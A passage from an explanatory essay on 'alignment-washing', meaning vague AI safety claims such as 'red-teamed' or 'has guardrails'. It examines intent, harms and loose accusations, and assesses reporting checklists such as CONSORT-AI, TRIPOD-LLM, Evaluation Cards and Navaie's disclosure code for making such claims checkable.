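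The third case changes if the laboratory publishes only "extensively red-teamed, details withheld for security" and gives no auditor access. The detail is then missing, and a laboratory full of specialists can't claim ignorance. The charge of alignment-washing is still unproved, because the red team may have done excellent work. The laboratory could resolve much of the doubt by publishing the number of attempts and successes.

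### Does washing require intent?

People who use these words disagree about whether washing has to be intentional. Some think it is deliberate by definition, while others think most of it happens without a conscious plan. The 2022 post *Safetywashing* says the most central examples of greenwashing involve deception, but that some of the hotel signs asking guests to reuse their towels must come from people who earnestly care. Ren and colleagues write that people can exploit confusion about safety "intentionally or not".

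A reasonable standard for alignment-washing is that whoever made the claim knew, or should have known, that it was misleading. If the charge required intent, hardly anyone could prove it without emails like the founders', but ignoring intent altogether would make the surgeons as guilty as the start-up. This standard covers a company that avoids finding out whether its claim is true, and it spares an author who had no reason to suspect a problem. A critic can also avoid the question of intent by criticising only the sentence. The objection "This could lead patients to think that clinicians trained the assistant" is useful whatever the surgeons intended.

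### Who gets hurt?

The most obvious harm is misplaced reliance. A surgeon who believes clinicians trained the assistant might let patients use it overnight with no nurse on duty. Zhou and colleagues cite a study in which certification raised people's trust before they used a system and made them less vigilant. That supports the worry, but nobody seems to have traced an injury to a phrase like "has guardrails". Doing so would be difficult because many other things affect how people use an assistant.

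Vague claims may also reduce the reward for careful work. "Two of us spent a day trying to get unsafe dosing advice" sounds less impressive than "rigorously red-teamed", even if the team making the second claim did less testing. De Almeida and colleagues found that seeing a labelled system made people trust an unlabelled one less. If a careless seller can use the label with little effort, an honest competitor that refuses to use it may lose customers.

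Buyers may eventually stop believing such claims, which would hurt honest companies too. *Why So Skeptical?*, an experiment with 757 people, found that scepticism about the trust seals on websites made people mistrust the companies behind the sites and feel less protected. A company with good red-teaming results could face the same suspicion if buyers come to distrust the term "red-teamed".

### The cost of a loose accusation

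A commenter on *Beware safety washing* fears that the term "safety washing" will become a "bludgeon" against anyone whose approach to safety the accuser dislikes. He argues that people can measure a company's carbon emissions, whereas nobody knows the correct approach to AI safety. For example, he considers reducing bias real safety work, but someone who worries mainly about human extinction might call it washing. The original poster agrees that this is a danger but doubts that the right approach to the climate or to humane food is as clear as the commenter implies.

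The four premises reduce this problem because an accuser can use them to judge whether the evidence supports a claim without having to agree with the claim's goal. A company that says it reduced racial bias, and publishes a fair test showing that it did, isn't alignment-washing, even if a critic thinks it should have worked on something else.

Loose accusations of alignment-washing can also discourage disclosure. A paper that mentions a day of informal testing gives critics something to attack, while one that says nothing about safety may escape notice. If a team is accused after reporting informal testing, it may leave the testing out of its next paper, and readers will have less information.

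Asking for the missing details before making the accusation takes little effort. The surgeons would probably reply that the supplier did the RLHF and offer to correct the paper. If the start-up won't say how many attacks it tried, the manager still can't be sure what it did, but the start-up can no longer claim that it didn't know what was missing.

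## Reporting checklists and whether they work

A reporting guideline is an agreed list of items that a type of study should report. By adopting one, a journal or conference can ask every team at once for details that critics would otherwise have to request one team at a time. Health researchers already have many such guidelines. *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists*, a systematic review, found 27 AI-specific guidelines and checklists published between 2020 and 2025. These can make a phrase like "has guardrails" easier to check only if they list the right details and authors supply them.

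### What the guidelines ask for

CONSORT-AI, the reporting guideline for AI trials, came out two years before ChatGPT and suits systems that stay fixed during a trial. Its checklist covers the algorithm version but, as Ko and colleagues point out, not the system prompt or settings such as temperature. A team could therefore report the version and still omit details a reader would need to rebuild its assistant.

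Newer guidelines fill some of these gaps. *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) covers medical studies that develop or test language models. It has 19 main items and 50 subitems, and 14 of the main items and 32 of the subitems apply to every kind of study. According to Ko and colleagues, the items include the model's name, version and last date of training, and its fine-tuning and "alignment strategy". MI-CLAIM-GEN, a checklist for generative AI in health, covers the base model and any helper models, such as one that retrieves documents. At least one of the two guidelines also covers the system prompt, the method of access and the output settings.

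Computing conferences have their own checklists. In 2022 the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), whose conferences are among the main venues for research on language processing, introduced one modelled on the 2021 checklist of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. According to Kunilovskaya and colleagues, the ACL checklist prompts authors to reflect on data, annotation and ethics. According to Navaie, NeurIPS's reproducibility programme requires code, data and hyperparameters, the settings that researchers choose for training, such as β in RLHF. Both would help readers more with questions about preference data than with questions about a filter on a hospital chatbot.

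For red teaming, Feffer and colleagues propose a question bank in three parts. Before the exercise, organisers state which version they are testing, which guardrails it already has, what harm they are looking for, how much risk they would accept and how they will judge success. During it, they record who took part and what instructions, resources, tools and access they had. Afterwards, they report who can read the results, why they withheld any details, what the exercise cost, who will fix the problems and how they will test the fixes. No question is specifically about the number of attempts and successes, so a team could answer "How successful was the activity?" without giving any figures. Feffer and colleagues say the bank still needs testing with the people who would use it.

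Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, try to document the tests behind models' published scores. For example, "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH" is ambiguous because MATH is a family of benchmarks. The card traces this score to results from the company Artificial Analysis for accuracy on the advanced problems in one version, MATH-500. It also flags missing settings needed to rerun the test. These are at least the temperature and the maximum length of an answer, and for an agent also the testing software, the plan and the limits on the run.

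A related proposal, Fairness Cards, covers guardrails more directly. Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026), in *Fairness Failure in Generative Models is an Evaluation Problem*, argue that safety filters affect who gets an answer, and that many audits hide this by discarding refusals. Their cards record the safety layers around a model and how often the system refuses requests about different groups. They also record the prompts, because results can depend on them. In one test, a small model's rate of stereotyped words passed a 5% limit for all four demographic groups compared when it continued stories, but for none of them when it wrote office memos.

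| | Model version | System prompt | Human feedback | Red teaming | Guardrails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CONSORT-AI | Version, and any change during the trial | – | – | – | – |
| TRIPOD-LLM | Name, version, last date of training | Prompt engineering | Fine-tuning and alignment strategy | – | – |
| MI-CLAIM-GEN | Base model and helper models | – | – | – | Steps on privacy and security |
| Feffer and colleagues' question bank | Version, with fine-tuning details | – | – | Purpose, team, instructions, results, fixes | Which ones were already in place |
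| Evaluation Cards | Model tested | Prompt template | – | – | – |
| Fairness Cards | Version | Default settings, including system prompts | – | – | Safety layers and refusal rates |

The TRIPOD-LLM and MI-CLAIM-GEN rows are based on Ko and colleagues' summary, and the Evaluation Cards row is based on the main fields its designers describe. A dash in these rows is therefore weaker evidence of a gap than a dash in the CONSORT-AI row.

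The checklists cover guardrails least well. No item in the table covers how many harmful cases a guardrail caught and how many it missed. Refusal rates come closest, but a high rate could mean that a filter works well or that it blocks harmless questions. There is a thorough set of questions for red teaming, but surgeons writing for a medical journal are unlikely to come across it.

TRIPOD-LLM includes human feedback as part of the "alignment strategy". Researchers may respond to this item with a careful account of the raters and their instructions, or with only the term "RLHF".

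Journal editors have begun to ask for more detail. In a July 2026 editorial, Birk and colleagues write that the base model, the system prompt and the guardrails all shape what a mental-health study measures. They recommend CONSORT-AI and several other frameworks to help authors describe their systems, but an author could follow CONSORT-AI fully without describing the prompt or the guardrails. The editorial also lists TRIPOD-AI and MI-CLAIM, but not their newer versions for language models and generative AI.

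### The MHAI chatbot

CHART is a reporting guideline for studies of chatbots that give health advice. *Development, system design, safety, and performance metrics of a conversational agent* (Villarreal-Zegarra, Paredes-Gonzales and colleagues, 2026) uses it to report on MHAI, a Peruvian platform for people already in treatment for depression or anxiety. Its supplements include the completed checklist and the chatbot's full prompt.

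Four members of the research team played three invented patients, including a divorced teacher whose children have left home. They chatted in English and Spanish with two versions of the chatbot, one running on GPT-4o and the other on Llama 3.1-8B, a much smaller free model. They scored 816 replies from 1 to 5 on eight criteria, and both versions averaged 4.80 for safety.

| | What a reader can check | What the main text leaves open |
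|---|---|---|
| Model version | GPT-4o and Llama 3.1-8B, tested on 20–21 September 2025 | Which release of GPT-4o |
| System prompt | The full text, the same for both models | Whether the tests included the therapy manuals that the platform adds |
| Human feedback | The team did no fine-tuning, so any RLHF was the suppliers' | How the suppliers did it |
| Red teaming | The team claims none; its members played ordinary patients | What happens when someone tries to make the chatbot fail |
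| Guardrails | Signs of suicidal thoughts in a questionnaire or a chat trigger an email to the clinical team, and the user sees where to get help | How many crises the system catches or misses, and how soon someone reads the email |

Villarreal-Zegarra and colleagues write that the platform puts clinical manuals into the text that GPT-4o receives, but in their results they report an average input of about 24 tokens (words or parts of words) per reply. Manuals would normally run to thousands of tokens. The count may cover only the user's message, in which case their cost estimate of $0.22 to $0.66 for ten sessions is too low. Or the tests may have run without the manuals, in which case the team tested something different from the platform it describes.

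Readers can also find a gap in the safety score, but only because the paper defines the score. A reply counts as safe if it does not stigmatise users, make them feel guilty, recommend particular drugs, or encourage them to stop treatment or harm themselves. A friendly reply that completely missed a hint of suicide could therefore get full marks for safety.

The paper reports that no reply received the lowest safety score. The 816 replies came from 48 conversations of 17 replies each, with 24 conversations per model. By the earlier rule for records with no failures, up to 12% of similar conversations with either model could still contain such a reply. Different people rated different conversations, so the researchers couldn't measure how well the raters agreed.

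The MHAI team acknowledges this, says that nobody has tried the alert system under real conditions, and has released its data. A clinic considering MHAI would know fairly precisely what to test next, which is more than most of the papers in earlier sections offer. But one paper can't show whether CHART made the difference, since a team that publishes its data might have published its prompt anyway.

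### Navaie's code for alignment research

Navaie, whose small count of alignment papers appeared in an earlier section, designed a much more demanding code for alignment specialists. A coder scores a paper on each of the code's eight principles: 0 for nothing beyond generic prose, 1 for partial evidence and 2 for meeting the standard.

| Principle | What earns a 2 |
|---|---|
| Transparency | Enough code, data and test material for proper scrutiny, or an account of what is withheld, why, who can see it and when that will be reconsidered |
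| Full reporting | Failures as well as successes, funding and conflicts of interest, and a way to correct errors |
| Proportionate claims | Measurable criteria, suitable baselines and at least one check of robustness |
| Independent verification | Replication or structured red teaming by outsiders, or materials built for hostile checking that others have actually used |
| Care of materials | Versioned files with a lasting identifier, a licence and someone responsible for them |
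| Red teaming | A stated threat, systematic tests, successes and failures, and materials for repeating the work or documented reasons for withholding them |
| Uncertainty | A list of assumptions and known unknowns, and a statement of the remaining risk |
| Relevance to decisions | What the result does and does not imply, and when someone should rely on it |

The phrase "was red-teamed" on its own would score 0 for red teaming. The surgery team's account of its 600 attempts might score 2, but to score well on verification, the team would still need outsiders to check its central claim.

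The code is also inconsistent about its eighth principle. In the list of principles, it is "epistemic hygiene", meaning practices such as appointing a devil's advocate and labelling speculation, but the scoring guide replaces this with relevance to decisions. Two laboratories could both adopt the code and do different things under that principle.

The most useful part for applied authors is probably the disclosure ladder, which gives four ways to release sensitive material:

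- **Public:** the authors release the code, the tests, the results and whatever data the law allows.
- **Redacted:** they publish the material with dangerous details removed, and record why.
- **Controlled:** vetted outsiders can examine the sensitive parts under agreed terms.
- **Delayed:** the authors announce now that the material exists and why they are holding it back, then release it when the risk has fallen.

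The surgery team could publish its success rate, let an auditor read the prompts that produced dangerous doses, and release those prompts once they no longer worked.

Navaie proposes that a committee decide what to withhold. It would include at least the lead researcher, an independent safety reviewer and an outside expert. They would sign a form that covers who could misuse the material, how likely and how serious that would be, whether redaction would be enough, which level they chose and when they will review it. A public log would name the committee members, so outsiders could at least tell who decided to write "details withheld for security", and anyone could appeal the decision.

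Navaie also expects people to game the code, and proposes seven defences:

- random checks of released materials;
- a lottery that picks important claims for outside verification;
- digital fingerprints that reveal later changes to files;
- a public place to report errors;
- the log of withheld material;
- required fields in every red-team report;
- disclosure of any special access that outsiders would not have.

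The lottery is probably the strongest of these, because a laboratory can't choose to submit only its safest claim. It would need money and willing reviewers. Navaie suggests that funders spend 5–10% of their safety-research budgets on such work.

Not every idea has to meet all eight principles. An exploratory paper can label its guesses, list its uncertainties and declare its conflicts of interest. A claim used to justify deploying a system has to meet all eight, unless the authors document an exception for dangerous information. If three surgeons wrote a paper that persuaded a hospital to adopt an assistant, a literal reading would require them to keep tamper-evident records and, to withhold anything, to set up a formal committee with minutes. That is realistic for a large AI company but not for three surgeons.

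Navaie tested whether people could use the scoring guide by applying it to eight well-known papers: four on RLHF and related training, two on red teaming and safety evaluation, one on models' internal workings and one on robustness. All eight scored 0 for full reporting and for uncertainty.

The paper reports agreement between coders of 0.79, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. However, the second coder scored only three papers, and the two coders gave the same score in about 20 of 24 cases. Some of that agreement was easy to reach, because every group of papers averaged 0 on two principles and 1 on two others. A coder who had learned these typical scores could get half the scores roughly right without reading closely. Measuring agreement on each principle separately would be more informative, but it would require many more papers.

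The discussion of the results also wrongly states that independent verification scored near zero in every group. The average was 0 for the red-teaming papers, but 0.75 for the RLHF papers and 1 for the papers on internal workings and robustness. Navaie presents the audit as a test of feasibility and says that nobody yet knows whether papers with higher scores are more reliable.

### What happened after the ACL checklist

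A checklist with excellent questions may still have no effect. Kunilovskaya and colleagues had data on human annotation from before and after the ACL checklist was introduced in 2022, which makes it possible to look for an effect in that case.

The researchers scored each annotation task by the share of relevant details that the paper reported. If the paper gave 10 of 16 relevant details, the task scored 0.625. Details that couldn't apply, such as agreement between raters when there was only one rater, didn't count. The researchers then used an interrupted time series, which extends the trend from the earlier years and compares it with what happened later.

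Scores rose steadily from 2018 to 2021. There was a modest step up in 2022, after which they rose more slowly. The researchers found no evidence that the checklist had produced a substantial immediate improvement.

The data can't show that the checklist failed or that it slowed progress. The earlier trend rests on only four years of papers and might not have continued. Some flattening is to be expected, because a share can't rise above 100% and authors probably add the easiest details first. Some authors may also have improved their reporting before 2022 because NeurIPS introduced its checklist in 2021, in which case part of any effect would be counted in the earlier trend.

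Kunilovskaya and colleagues also considered whether a change in the mix of papers could have pulled the average score down. After 2022, far more papers used people to judge models' outputs, and authors describe this work less fully than the building of datasets. But scores levelled off for both kinds of work at about the same time, so the change in mix can't be the full explanation.

The study has no comparison group. If papers at similar conferences without a checklist had stopped improving altogether, the ACL result would look like a success. The study gives good reason to doubt that a checklist alone produces a large, quick improvement, but little basis for a stronger conclusion.

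### Nine trials that cited CONSORT-AI

The evidence on CONSORT-AI comes from comparing authors who cited the guideline with authors who didn't. Ko and colleagues reviewed 74 reports of generative-AI trials, of which nine cited CONSORT-AI and 46 named no reporting guideline.

The nine papers that cited the guideline fully reported 64.0% of the items that applied to them, compared with 46.6% for the other 65, or about nine items versus six and a half on a 14-item list. After correcting for the number of comparisons, Ko and colleagues found clear differences on only two items: whether others could access the system or its code, and how people interacted with it when entering information. The main technical gaps, such as how poor input was handled, remained, and citing the guideline made no clear difference to whether papers reported the system's version.

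Ko and colleagues infer that enforcing CONSORT-AI could improve reporting on the two items where the groups differed. Enforcement might help, but the comparison doesn't show that it would, because authors chose whether to cite the guideline. Careful authors may be more likely to cite a guideline and to report more. Some journals may also both ask for the guideline and have stricter reviewers.

The review's lists also show that seven of the nine citing reports tested a system that researchers had customised or built, compared with 28 of the other 65. People who build a system know more about it than people who open ChatGPT in a browser, and they can more easily give others access to it. One of the nine was the only trial in the review that didn't involve a language model. It tested software that reconstructs medical images, the kind of system CONSORT-AI fits best.

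The review lists one of the nine reports both as citing CONSORT-AI and as naming no guideline. With so few reports, each one has a large effect on the results.

Ko and colleagues' most useful contribution may be to separate three reasons why a report lacks a detail. If authors don't know they should report something, publicity or enforcement could help. If a checklist item doesn't suit language models, it needs rewriting. And if no item covers the detail, authors can follow the checklist perfectly and still leave it out. CONSORT-AI, for example, has no item for the system prompt, though four of the nine reports that cited the guideline included it.

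There is even less evidence on TRIPOD-LLM, which covers prompts. Of the eight studies in *Multiturn Large Language Model–Based Conversational Agents for Patients With Cancer and Caregivers*, only one cited it. That study was also the only one to report a system prompt, but it didn't give its prompts in full.

### Would stricter checklists help?

Authors can satisfy a checklist without telling readers much. In Ko and colleagues' scoring, for example, a report that named only "GPT-4" got partial credit on the version item. A journal that enforced this item more strictly would get more version numbers, but not prompts. Checklists can make box-ticking harder by asking for counts and wording where they now accept a yes or a general description. A team that did almost no red teaming can tick yes if asked whether it red-teamed the system, but if asked how many attempts it made and how many succeeded,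 it would have to disclose how little it did, lie or leave a visible blank.

Navaie acknowledges that a determined company could still fill in every box with documents that look impressive but lack substance. Random outside checks would help more than a longer form, because they would make false answers risky.

Longer forms also take authors more time. Every study that follows TRIPOD-LLM has to report at least 32 subitems, and a trial may have to follow a general guideline as well. Reuel and colleagues argue that manual forms duplicate work and that researchers have not widely adopted them. They want software to collect most of the information from already published material. Their tool covers 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, and it shows readers what is missing without grading anyone.

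Software can make checking cheaper. Kunilovskaya and colleagues spent about €8,300 on running a language model over 1,995 candidate papers, or roughly €4 each. They estimate that reading 61 papers by hand took €6,300 of staff time, or more than €100 each. The human work included repeated readings and discussions to settle disagreements, so the comparison overstates the savings, but a journal could still afford to screen every submission this way. An editor could then ask for a missing prompt before publication, when authors have the strongest reason to provide it.

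Automated checks can also count gaps in their own data as gaps in reporting. In Reuel and colleagues' collection, 96.5% of results lacked at least one of the settings needed to repeat the test. The tool takes its results from leaderboards, testing software and contributors, so a setting printed in a company's PDF might not have reached it. The typical benchmark had only 10.7% of the documentation they looked for. But the tool had matched documentation cards for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks, so many fields for the others would be blank however well their creators had described them. Software that finds "twelve nurses compared 4,000 pairs" in a paper also can't verify that the nurses existed, whereas an auditor with access to the records could.

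Better reporting forms do little when suppliers won't disclose information. An applied team can report that its supplier didn't provide the details, but the details are still missing. Reuel and colleagues examined 180 pairings of a model and a benchmark for which both the developer and an outsider had reported results. They found none of the basic settings in the developers' entries and 16.6% of them in the outsiders' entries. The disclosure ladder lets suppliers share sensitive details without publishing them, but suppliers must choose to use it.

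Navaie explains why reporting checklists may not work. A laboratory that accepts hostile checking bears the burden alone while its competitors move faster. Conferences, funders and regulators can change this by making the same demands of everyone. Large customers can also change it by refusing to buy from a supplier that won't let an auditor see the evidence.

Guidelines also go out of date. CONSORT-AI refers to "the AI algorithm", but a current assistant may combine a base model, a search program, a system prompt and filters. Ko and colleagues suggest extending the guideline with requirements that already exist elsewhere, which would be quicker than starting again. An item will last longer if it describes what readers need to be able to do. For example, "Report everything someone would need to run the same system" would have covered system prompts before most doctors had heard of them. Such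 a broad item leaves more to the author's judgement, so it needs a short list of current examples that editors can revise every year.

Nobody seems to have run an experiment to show whether any of this works. Navaie's plan for testing the code comes close in its last stage, where a journal, funder or laboratory would apply the code to one group of projects and compare them with another group working under the existing rules. A medical journal could more simply choose half of its language-model submissions at random and send their authors a one-page form asking for the model version, the system prompt, who did any RLHF, how many red-team attempts succeeded, and what each guardrail caught and missed. Coders who didn't know which authors had received the form could then count how many of those details appeared in the published papers.
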